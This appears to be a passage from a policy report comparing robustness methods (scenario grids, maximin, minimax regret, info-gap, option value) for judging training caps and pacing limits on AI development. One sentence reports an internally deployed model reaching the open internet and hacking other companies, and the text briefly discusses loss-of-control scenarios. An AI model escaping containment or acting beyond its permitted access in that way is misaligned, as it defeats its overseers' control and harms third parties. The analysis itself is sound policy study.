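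| Dangerous level | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the cap | Holds (4.2 years) | Fails (2.6) | Fails (1.7) | Fails (1.1) |
| 1,000 times the cap | Holds (6.3) | Holds (3.9) | Fails (2.5) | Fails (1.7) |
| 10,000 times the cap | Holds (8.4) | Holds (5.1) | Holds (3.3) | Fails (2.2) |

The cap holds in six of the 12 cases and fails in the other six. Scenario discovery is easy here. The box "efficiency grows at least 16x a year" contains five of the failures and one success, so its coverage and density are both 83%. Lowering the threshold to 6x captures every failure but also includes three successes, which reduces density to 67%. Raising it to 60x increases density to 100% but misses half of the failures. No box defined by the dangerous level alone does as well as the 16x box. For example, "at most 1,000 times the cap" also contains five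 of the six failures, but it includes three successes.

An obvious revision is to make the cap ten times tighter. The dangerous level is then 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times the cap, and the cap holds in 8 of 12 cases, two more than before, at 6x and 16x. It still fails in every case at 60x, where it lasts 2.8 years at best. To last three years at that rate, the cap would have to be 1/216,000 of the dangerous level.

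A revision aimed at efficiency growth may help more, because efficiency growth explains the failures better. If restrictions on research doubled the time developers needed for any given efficiency gain, the original cap would last twice as long in every case and hold in 11 of 12. Nobody knows whether restrictions could achieve that, so a full test would include their effectiveness as another uncertain factor. Another possible revision is to stop developers from training on the outputs of stronger models, since the 16x and 60x rates measure catch-up.

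The three-year estimate for the safety work is also a guess. If the work took two years, the original cap would hold in 9 of 12 cases, one more than the tighter cap would over three years. If it took five, the original cap would hold in only 3. By this count, speeding up safety research by a year would help more than tightening the cap tenfold.

A test with only one measure of success can mislead. If the only aim is to keep dangerous models out of reach, a tighter cap always looks at least as good, and a ban on all training looks best. The test also needs to count the useful models that the cap prohibits. The tighter cap permits a tenth as much compute in all 12 futures, but it turns failure into success in only two. The original cap already succeeds in six of the others, and the tighter cap still fails in the remaining four.

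Efficiency growth is the unknown that matters most over the ranges in this grid, which is a reason to spend money on measuring it. The grid does not show how likely each case is, so it gives no reason to doubt someone who is sure that efficiency grows 3x a year and ignores the other three columns.

### Applications to AI so far

RAND has used robust decision making to test AI policies, but not limits on training or release. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. The model distinguishes between horizontal automation, in which machines take over people's tasks, and vertical automation, in which already automated tasks become more productive. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much productivity improved and how much tasks depended on one another.

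Sytsma judged each package by growth in income and inequality, by how often it reached a target, and by regret, the gap between its result and that of the best choice in the same future. Whatever the objective, the best-performing packages all strongly encouraged vertical automation. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread without help. For a government that wants to maintain growth and contain inequality, Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation. This resembles a mild limit on deployment, but it is meant to contain inequality, and Sytsma's measures of success do not include catastrophe.

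No published study appears to have put a training cap or deployment limit through a full RDM analysis. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2023 series of forum articles for AI governance researchers, explained how one might work. Possible uncertain factors included the number of secret laboratories, the growth of effective compute and the FLOP per second needed to run AGI. The policies included licences, audits and monitoring of the chip supply. The author told a reader that there were no existing attempts, and that earlier models of AI governance had mostly used game theory or standard macroeconomics.

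In 2026 another researcher, who had still seen no exploratory modelling of AI governance, proposed an open-source model that think tanks could adapt and run over tens of thousands of futures. The researcher also suggested a consultancy to build custom versions. The researcher's main doubt was whether think tanks would have the capacity to use them.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues came closer to an application by asking what a government must be able to do whichever AI crisis occurs. They collected scenarios of four classes, which were loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they defined three either-or questions for each class, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. They then rated government capabilities, such as containing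 a model's deployment, against each scenario. A capability had to pass tests of whether it applied, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the researchers treat the results as tentative. Coordination within government and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When only capabilities that could decide the outcome counted, coordination fell to 4% of scenarios and containing deployment rose to 32%, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If that holds up, a government with a good law limiting deployment could still fail because it lacked another capability needed to enforce it.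 But the ratings came from the research team's judgement, not from a simulation, and the method provides no guidance on when to tighten or lift a limit.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making (RDM) for the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. It argues that parties who must first agree on a forecast either deadlock or become overconfident. The paper proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, but it does not run a model.

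A simpler test needs no model. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI fail this test. A written scenario can expose a missing step, such as who inspects the chips, that a model would never reveal if its builders had assumed that inspections work. But one story covers only one path through the uncertain factors, so it would not show that a cap works at 6x a year and fails at 16x.

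### How far to trust the results

The erosion formula assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate, and changing that assumption can change the result. If AI-assisted research doubled the rate each year, from 3x in the first year to 6x in the second and 12x in the third, the original cap would hold in only 3 of the 12 cases. If the cap slowed efficiency growth to 1.5x a year, as the figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could, the cap would hold at all three dangerous levels.

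One remedy is to treat the choice of model as another uncertain factor. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), climate researchers assembled 100 model structures from the published literature, found the best policy under each, and tested all 100 policies across a range of futures. They ranked the policies by their largest regret and found that allowing for disagreement between models favoured faster cuts in emissions. AI researchers could do the same with models of constant, accelerating and compute-limited progress. But they have far fewer published models to draw on, and those models may all leave out the same thing.

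The cap's record also depends on the ranges tested. Dropping the 60x column, on the grounds that it measures catch-up, would raise the record from 6 of 12 to 6 of 9 without any change to the cap. It is better to report the boundary between success and failure than the count, because the boundary stays the same whichever columns the analyst includes. The cap lasts three years if efficiency multiplies each year by less than the cube root of the ratio between the dangerous level and the cap, which is 4.6x for a ratio of 100, 10x for 1,000 and about 22x for 10,000. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, 10x a year, is exactly the boundary for a ratio of 1,000.

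In a larger model, analysts can also search for futures that would overturn their conclusions. An early RAND study compared carbon taxes alone with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies, and found the combination better over most of the futures it examined. That conclusion rested on only six of the model's 30 uncertain factors, so the researchers had a program search the others for counter-examples. It found none, but such a search can only vary factors included in the model.

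Counting the futures in which a limit works implicitly assigns them probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. Saying that a cap "works in half of the futures" is informative only if each future deserves equal weight. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues concede that leaving scenarios unweighted is "a stance and not neutrality", because the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting. They mention a set of 15 American emergency-planning scenarios that skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism because 12 of them concerned it.

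Suppose two advisers agree that the three dangerous levels are equally likely but disagree about efficiency. The first assigns probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to rates of 3x, 6x, 16x and 60x. The second assigns them 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The original cap then has a 75% chance of holding according to the first adviser and 25% according to the second. The tighter cap has a 90% chance according to the first and 40% according to the second. The advisers disagree greatly about whether either cap will work, but both think tightening it adds 15 percentage points, because tightening helps only at 6x and 16x, and both give those two rates a combined probability of 45%. Running the grid with several sets of probabilities can therefore show which disagreements affect a decision.

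Strategic behaviour is harder to deal with, because developers will respond to a cap in a way that rain does not respond to a water plan. They may hide training runs, hurry to finish large ones before the rule starts, or put more effort into methods that the rule does not count. If the tighter cap led a developer to train secretly with ten times the permitted compute, that cap would hold in 6 of 12 cases, no better than the original cap with full compliance. Uncertainty can change behaviour too. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. The rows of the grid treat the dangerous level as a fact about technology, but uncertainty about that level may also affect how many developers comply.

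An analyst can treat evasion as an uncertain factor and test how much of it the cap could withstand. Agent-based models can add more detail by simulating many actors, each following its own rules and reacting to the others. The RAND carbon study used one to represent companies that learned about new technologies from each other. But the modeller has to write the rules, and there is little evidence about how an AI company would behave under a cap it had never faced. Mengesha's registry could provide some evidence, since companies would have to file their intended responses. They may not want to, because ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests requiring them to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared occurred.

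## Ranking limits without agreed probabilities

A stress test shows where each limit fails, but officials still have to choose one. A strict limit may prevent the worst outcome but give up large benefits in futures where nothing would have gone wrong, while a loose one keeps those benefits but may allow the worst outcome. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making this choice. People who agree on how each limit would perform in each future can still prefer different limits because they use different rules.

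### Four rules

- Expected value multiplies an option's result in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the products. The option with the highest total ranks first.
- Maximin compares only the worst result of each option and ranks the least bad of them first. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it in 1950.
- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares shortfalls. An option's regret in a given future is the best result any available option achieves there minus its own result. The option whose largest regret is smallest ranks first.
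- Satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon, sets a minimum acceptable result and favours the option that meets it in the most futures. The earlier count of cases in which a training cap lasted three years was a satisficing test.

If v(x, s) is the value of option x in future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future, the first three rules choose the x that gives

- the largest sum of p(s) × v(x, s) over all futures, for expected value;
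- the largest value of min v(x, s), for maximin;
- the smallest value of max [best v in s − v(x, s)], for minimax regret.

Only expected value needs probabilities.

### One table and three answers

Suppose AI progress could be slow, fast but manageable, or fast and dangerous. The invented figures below combine benefits and harms on a single scale.

| Policy | Slow | Fast and manageable | Fast and dangerous |
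|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 30 | −100 |
| Moderate limit | 8 | 22 | −28 |
| Tight limit | 4 | 10 | −10 |

If an official gives the dangerous future a 5% chance and divides the rest evenly between the other two, the expected value of no limit is 0.475 × 10 + 0.475 × 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 14.0. The expected value is 12.85 for the moderate limit and 6.15 for the tight one, so no limit ranks highest.

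Under maximin, the worst results are −100, −28 and −10, and the tight limit ranks first. For minimax regret, the best results in the three futures are 10, 30 and −10, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Slow | Fast and manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Moderate limit | 2 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Tight limit | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The moderate limit ranks first by a narrow margin. Satisficing can support opposite policies, depending on the minimum officials set. If they require at least 9, having no limit succeeds in two futures and each of the other policies succeeds in one. If they accept −10 or better, only the tight limit succeeds in all three futures.

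Each rule has a weakness that matters for AI. Expected value depends on probabilities that nobody can pin down. If the remaining probability is split evenly, the moderate limit ranks above no limit once the chance of danger exceeds 6.5%, and the tight limit ranks first above 31%. Moving from 5% to 7% is therefore enough to change the ranking, and experts disagree by far more than that. The ranking also depends on how the remaining probability is split. At a 5% chance of danger, the moderate limit ranks first if the chance of slow progress is above two thirds, because a limit gives up little when there is little progress to lose. Someone who expects slow progress may therefore have more reason to accept a limit than an optimist who sees the same chance of danger.

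Maximin compares limits only by their worst cases. If the moderate limit yielded 2,200 instead of 22 in the manageable future, maximin would still rank the tight limit first, even with a one-in-a-billion chance of danger. Minimax regret accounts for lost benefits, but it also gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one.

If an analyst expresses ignorance by giving every future the same probability, the ranking can depend on how the futures are divided. In this table, equal probabilities put the tight limit first, with an average of 1.3 against 0.7 for the moderate limit and −20 for none. But suppose the analyst splits "slow" into two futures, one with slow hardware progress and one with slow research, and each limit has the same result in both. Each of the four futures now gets a quarter of the probability. The moderate limit averages 2.5 and the tight one 2.0, so the ranking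 changes without any new information about AI. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because a duplicate column leaves the largest loss and the largest regret unchanged.

### Adding a ban that nobody chooses

A fourth option, a total ban on AI development, yields −5 if progress would have been slow, −10 if it would have been fast and manageable, and 0 if it would have been dangerous. At a 5% chance of danger, the ban's expected value is about −7, the lowest of the four. Under maximin it ties with the tight limit, because the worst result of each is −10. The usual tie-break compares the next-worst results, 4 for the tight limit and −5 for the ban, and puts the tight limit first. The ban also loses under minimax regret, but including it changes which of the other policies wins.

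| Policy | Slow | Fast and manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate limit | 2 | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| Tight limit | 6 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total ban | 15 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Adding the ban to the list raises the best available outcome in the dangerous future from −10 to 0, so every other policy's regret there rises by 10. The moderate limit's largest regret therefore rises from 18 to 28. The tight limit's largest regret stays at 20 because it occurs in the manageable future, where the ban does badly and the best outcome is still 30. This reverses the ranking of the two limits, although neither has changed.

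Any extra option that yields more than −8 in the dangerous future would have this effect, however bad it was elsewhere. This lets people manipulate the result. An advocate of the tight limit could propose a ban solely to make the moderate limit look worse. An opponent could then propose a heavily subsidised race that yields 39 in the manageable future and −1,000 in the dangerous one. The race would never be chosen, but it would raise the tight limit's largest regret to 29 and make the moderate limit rank first again.

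Defenders of minimax regret answer that regret should depend on what was possible. If a ban could have prevented all harm, a moderate limit exposes officials to a larger avoidable loss than the one calculated from the shorter list, which left out the ban. Defenders also argue that an official chooses from one actual list, so an inconsistency between that list and a hypothetical one harms nobody. To prevent manipulation, they would settle which options are feasible before anyone calculates regret.

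This defence is reasonable where everyone agrees on which policies are feasible. With AI, people dispute whether any government or coalition could enforce a ban. Under minimax regret, including the ban among the options can change which of two milder limits ranks higher, even if nobody intends to choose the ban. Analysts can avoid this dependence on the list of options by measuring every policy against a fixed benchmark, but they must then justify the benchmark. In this example, a benchmark of 0 in the dangerous future favours the tight limit, and a benchmark of −10 favours the moderate one.

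### How wrong the best estimate can be

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, ranks policies by how wrong a best estimate could be before each policy's result fell below an acceptable minimum. The policy that tolerates the largest error ranks first. The method needs neither probabilities nor a complete list of futures.

Take a training cap that must keep dangerous models out of reach for three years. Suppose the best estimates are that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and that a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the cap. Let both estimates be wrong in the unfavourable direction by a factor of h, so that efficiency grows 3h-fold a year and the dangerous level is only 1,000/h times the cap. The cap lasts long enough if

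(3h)³ ≤ 1,000/h,

which is true for h up to about 2.5. A cap ten times tighter tolerates an error of about 4.4, so it ranks higher.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who works on decision-making, objects that this is only a local test. It searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't assess futures beyond that point. Under deep uncertainty, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the futures that matter may be far from it. If the analyst had started from 16x a year instead of 3x, the original cap would have failed at the starting point and tolerated no error.

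A local test can also favour a policy that fails over a much wider range of outcomes. Suppose only the growth rate of efficiency is uncertain. One cap works up to 10x a year and fails at every higher rate. A looser cap works up to 6x, fails between 6x and 8x, and works again from 8x to 60x because a clause tightens it drastically if growth passes 8x. Info-gap analysis starting from 3x favours the first cap because it first fails at a higher rate. Yet at rates up to 60x, the first cap fails everywhere above 10x, while the looser one fails only between 6x and 8x.

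Ben-Haim's supporters reply that analysts often have an estimate they partly trust but no basis for saying where the range of possible values ends. The supporters think it is more honest to test outwards from that estimate than to use a grid with arbitrary edges. This is a fair point for quantities that have been measured reasonably well, but published estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely that starting from any one of them assumes away much of the disagreement.

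In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues leave info-gap analysis out of their comparison of measures for the same reason. They add that the method assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor, as it does in the example with its single h.

### Why the measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues compare 11 measures of robustness and explain their differences by breaking each measure into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to use an option's raw results, its regret or a pass or fail. The analyst then chooses which futures to count, such as only the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the chosen results into one number, for example by averaging them. Measures that handle these steps in the same way tend to produce similar rankings, and the way of combining results had the most influence.

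They tested the measures on three water systems: 72 ways to expand the supply in southern Adelaide, Australia, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river. They then checked whether two measures ranked each pair of options in the same order. Minimax regret and equal-weight averaging agreed on 89% to 100% of pairs in all three systems. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 98% of pairs for the lake and the river, but on only 46% for Adelaide.

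Adelaide differed because many of its options had zero reliability in the worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin uses only that future, so it ranked these options equally. A study of AI limits could easily have the same problem. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which a secret project causes a catastrophe whatever the official policy is, and every policy scores −100. Maximin then ranks no limit, a moderate limit and a tight limit equally. Minimax regret still ranks the moderate limit first, because all the policies score the same in the added future and so have no regret there.

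How much the measures disagree also depends on the options. If one option beats another in every future, the choice of measure hardly matters. But in the table of AI limits, the policies' order in the dangerous future is exactly the reverse of their order in the other two, so a small change in the weight given to each future can change which policy ranks first.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. If a city must not run out of water, planners should check whether each option meets that requirement. If they mainly want to avoid paying for infrastructure nobody needs, regret is more suitable. Both concerns apply to AI, since society may want to rule out a catastrophe and also avoid giving up useful models unnecessarily. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which applies five measures to European energy policy, recommends using several of them together. This will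 not settle the choice when the measures conflict, but officials can see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

### The argument from ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, look for policies on which the rules do not conflict. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects expected value as a guide to AI policy. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so published risk estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

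Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In terms of the table, such a policy raises some entries and lowers none, so people can adopt it without agreeing on probabilities. They think many measures for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, meet this standard. Some protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. Others build technical expertise in government, fund research on risks or require developers to be transparent. A third group includes early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known threats.

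Restrictions do worse by this standard because they can be harmful if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. A single leak or a cheaper way to train models could then defeat the policy.

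In May 2026 they extended the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They compare restrictions on AI with the American government's attempts to control encryption. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They estimate that rivals can match the leading AI models within months, so nonproliferation delays the spread of new capabilities by a few months at most. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

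This challenges the table's entries for the dangerous future. If a moderate limit improved the result there only from −100 to −95, it would have a higher expected value than no limit only if the chance of danger exceeded 50%. But the estimate of a few months applies to limits on who may have a model. A training cap that binds every developer also holds back the followers, so the gap between leaders and followers does not measure how long the cap remains effective. Such a cap still becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that enforcement becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

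Resilience also changes how much a limit is worth, but doesn't necessarily replace it. Suppose better defences reduce the loss in the dangerous future from 100 to 40 with no limit, and from 28 to 20 with a moderate limit. The chance of danger needed to justify the moderate limit then rises from 6.5% to 20%. The case for a limit therefore depends heavily on how much defences can achieve, which probably differs between threats. Narayanan and Kapoor point to decades in which defenders used automated tools to find software flaws before attackers did. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. The Institute for Progress is less optimistic about biology, because protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching software.

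Some of their resilience measures also fail the test they set. Their fourth group, which includes open model releases and competing regulators, helps if AI is ordinary but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for the structure of regulation, but developers cannot take back published weights if AI turns out to be more dangerous than they expected.

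*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises their position as the claim that drastic interventions make things worse if AI is normal. The table shows the same loss, since when progress is slow the tight limit yields 4 instead of 10. It doesn't show that this loss outweighs the protection in the dangerous future. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that comparison by preferring policies acceptable to people with different beliefs. They do so partly because they see little room for compromise between their own forecasts and the rapid progress described in *AI 2027*, a difficulty they discuss in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

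In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made the condition on their view explicit, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Someone who thinks that discontinuity may be close can therefore accept much of the argument and still want a limit on the use of AI in AI research.

### Preparing to pace

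The Institute for Progress proposes preparing for such a limit without imposing one yet. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating their research. They found it much harder to measure the risks and the case for pacing as a response.

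They propose that any measure adopted now should pass five tests:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
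- It avoids creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Their 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main centre for testing AI. They also call for a data centre where outsiders could verify every use of the chips, for intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing, and for guidelines drawn up with China on managing rapid growth in capabilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, values the recommendations because they would give governments more options later.

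Calling a measure "low-regret" still involves judgement about the entries in a table. Better testing is useful in almost any future, but this is less clear for stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which are also among the 23. The controls might give the United States more time and leverage, or make China less willing to agree on the joint guidelines. A measure can also look harmless in every future considered because the analysis left out one in which it does harm.

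If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues want the government to define in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that passed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to serving customers, developing applications or improving safety. Capabilities might still advance much faster than today. Fist and colleagues hope that concrete thresholds will make compromise easier, because much of the disagreement is about how far automation can go. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to it.

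In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation.

Preparation adds another row to the table. Suppose it lowers the result by half a point in every future and lets the government impose the moderate limit if it recognises the danger in time. Suppose also that the late limit works as well as one in force from the start. In the dangerous future, preparation then scores −28.5 with a timely warning and −100.5 without one. How preparation compares with the moderate limit depends on how likely the warning is.

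| Chance of the dangerous future | Chance of a timely warning above which preparation beats a moderate limit now |
|---|---|
| 5% | Any |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 86% |

At a 5% chance of danger, preparation also beats doing nothing if the chance of a timely warning is above 14%. Under both maximin and minimax regret, preparation alone is not the best choice, because the full catastrophe can still happen if the warning is missed. Supporters of preparing first therefore need at least a rough estimate of the chance that the warning will come in time, and that chance depends on what companies disclose.

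### Whether preparation comes too late

People who favor immediate limits doubt that the warning will come early enough. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. On this view, the slowdown has to come before the standards, because companies will otherwise build dangerous models before governments have the institutions to assess them. Anthropic also thinks recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

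Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress provide some of the evidence for this reply. They expect that automated research could accelerate progress quickly and with limited warning, and they say the US government lacks the institutions to keep up. According to their analysis, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internally deployed model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. In August they noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. METR later detected an acceleration at Anthropic, but only with extensive access to the company.

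If the preparations took two years, AI time horizons would grow about 11-fold at the seven-month doubling time that the Institute for Progress uses, or 64-fold at a four-month doubling time. By the time inspectors were ready, frontier models could be well past a threshold that seemed distant when Congress approved the money.

The case for preparing first is that a limit imposed today would also depend on institutions that do not exist. A government that cannot tell risky research from other computing would have to impose a crude limit. Fist and colleagues cite a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep computing power from people working on other problems. They worry that public pressure after a serious incident will lead to rules like this if nobody has prepared better ones.

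This objection is stronger against some limits than others. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would sacrifice a lot if the danger proved remote, and it needs an extensive inspection system, so it fails the third test and probably the fifth. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model works on its successors does better. It leaves public release alone, and little is lost while each model speeds up research only slightly. A legal requirement would also spare cautious American companies from waiting while their domestic rivals continue. The wait does less well on the first test, because it would apply to every significantly better model, dangerous or not. It would still need some enforcement, but inspectors could start by checking dates while the government learned to judge the research itself.

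## Whether the prospect of learning favours a tighter limit now

Supporters of an immediate limit can argue that the world will soon know more about AI, and that nobody should take an irreversible step just before then. Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s about developing wild land. Later research found that the prospect of learning can also favour moving sooner, especially when people learn about a technology's possible dangers by using it.

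### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of land that its owner could preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know which use is better. She can act on that knowledge only if she has not already developed the land. Claude Henry published the same idea in the same year. Analysts who plan around the average forecast ignore the owner's freedom to choose later, so they undervalue waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

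The missing amount is the option value:

option value = (average result of choosing after learning the truth) − (best average result of choosing now).

The value of learning before deciding is never negative, because an owner who learns the truth can still make whatever choice she would have made without it. This value also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher shows that a company can use the same formula to decide when to postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

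To apply this to AI, suppose that scaling up (training and using much larger systems) yields 6 in each of two periods if AI is safe. If AI is dangerous, scaling in either period leads to a total loss of 100, and nobody can reverse it. The chance of danger is 10%. Scaling now is then worth

0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8.

A limit yields nothing in the first period. If people know the truth by the second period, they scale up only if AI is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If they have learned nothing, scaling up would be worth 5.4 − 10 = −4.6, so they keep the limit and get 0. If the chance of learning the truth in time is q, the limit is therefore worth 5.4q, which is more than the 0.8 from scaling up now when q exceeds about 15%. An analyst who ignored learning would value the limit at 0 and scale up now.

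In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) warn against confusing option value with the net advantage of waiting. The net advantage can be negative because waiting gives up the benefits of the first period. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible steps are always wrong. In the AI example, whether to favour a tighter limit now is highly sensitive to the chance of danger.

| Chance of danger | Value of scaling now | Value of a limit if people learn the truth | Chance of learning above which the limit wins |
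|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 5.9 | None is enough |
| 6% | 5.3 | 5.6 | 94% |
| 8% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 12% | −1.4 | 5.3 | Any |

With these payoffs, the prospect of learning changes the decision only if the chance of danger is between about 5.7% and 10.7%. Below that range, scaling up now is better even if officials are certain to learn the truth, and above it, the limit is better even if they learn nothing. An official who puts the chance of danger at 2% and one who puts it at 20% will therefore disagree about the limit however much research is under way.

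The example also assumes that people either learn the whole truth or know that they have learned nothing, but real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test always clears a safe system but misses half of the dangerous ones. If people rely on it, the limit is worth 5.4 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.4, which is less than scaling now. The test would have to catch at least 54% of dangerous systems for the limit to be the better choice. An even chance of learning the whole truth is worth much more, 2.7, because people who know they have learned nothing keep the limit, while people who trust a faulty test sometimes scale up a dangerous system. The testers who told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe were in the first group, since they knew they had not learned the answer.

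### When more learning calls for less caution

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) found a general condition for when the prospect of better information should make people more cautious. Suppose two societies hold the same beliefs about a danger today, but one expects better research. That research would move its estimate of the chance of danger from, say, 10% to near zero or near certainty. The society that expects to learn should hold back more today if the future harm from going ahead, averaged over those possible estimates, is greater than the harm expected under the original estimate, and hold back less if it is smaller.

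The AI example meets the condition for more caution. If the believed probability that AI is dangerous stays at 10%, an official committed to scaling in the second period loses 4.6 compared with keeping the limit. If the official instead learns whether AI is dangerous, being committed loses nothing when it is safe and 100 when it is dangerous, or 10 on average. The difference of 5.4 is the option value.

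Many harms build up gradually, though, and people can reduce them later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, model a product that people enjoy now but that may prove toxic. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to accumulated use. Better research gives society a reason to put off sacrifices, because it will be able to cut back sharply if the news is bad. But society will also use more of the product if the news is good, which exposes it to more risk and gives it a reason to build up a margin of safety in advance.

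The reason for early caution wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If v(x) is the value people get from consuming x, then

- absolute risk aversion = −v″(x) / v′(x);
- prudence = −v‴(x) / v″(x).

Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain. In a family of value functions that economists often use, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. If γ is 0.5, prudence is 1.5/x and twice risk aversion is 1/x, so a society that expects better research should restrict the product more today. If γ is 2, prudence is 3/x and twice risk aversion is 4/x, so it should restrict the product less.

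No experiment on AI can settle the value of γ, because γ describes how people value gains and losses. Adding irreversibility to the model leaves this condition essentially the same. Gollier and Treich conclude that the general case for keeping options open has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that irreversibility justifies caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which in this family of functions means a high γ.

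The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for losing control of a system or publishing the weights of a dangerous one, which resemble developing the land, than for job losses and disinformation. Those harms may grow with use and allow a partial retreat, so they are closer to the toxic product.

### Losses that waiting makes permanent

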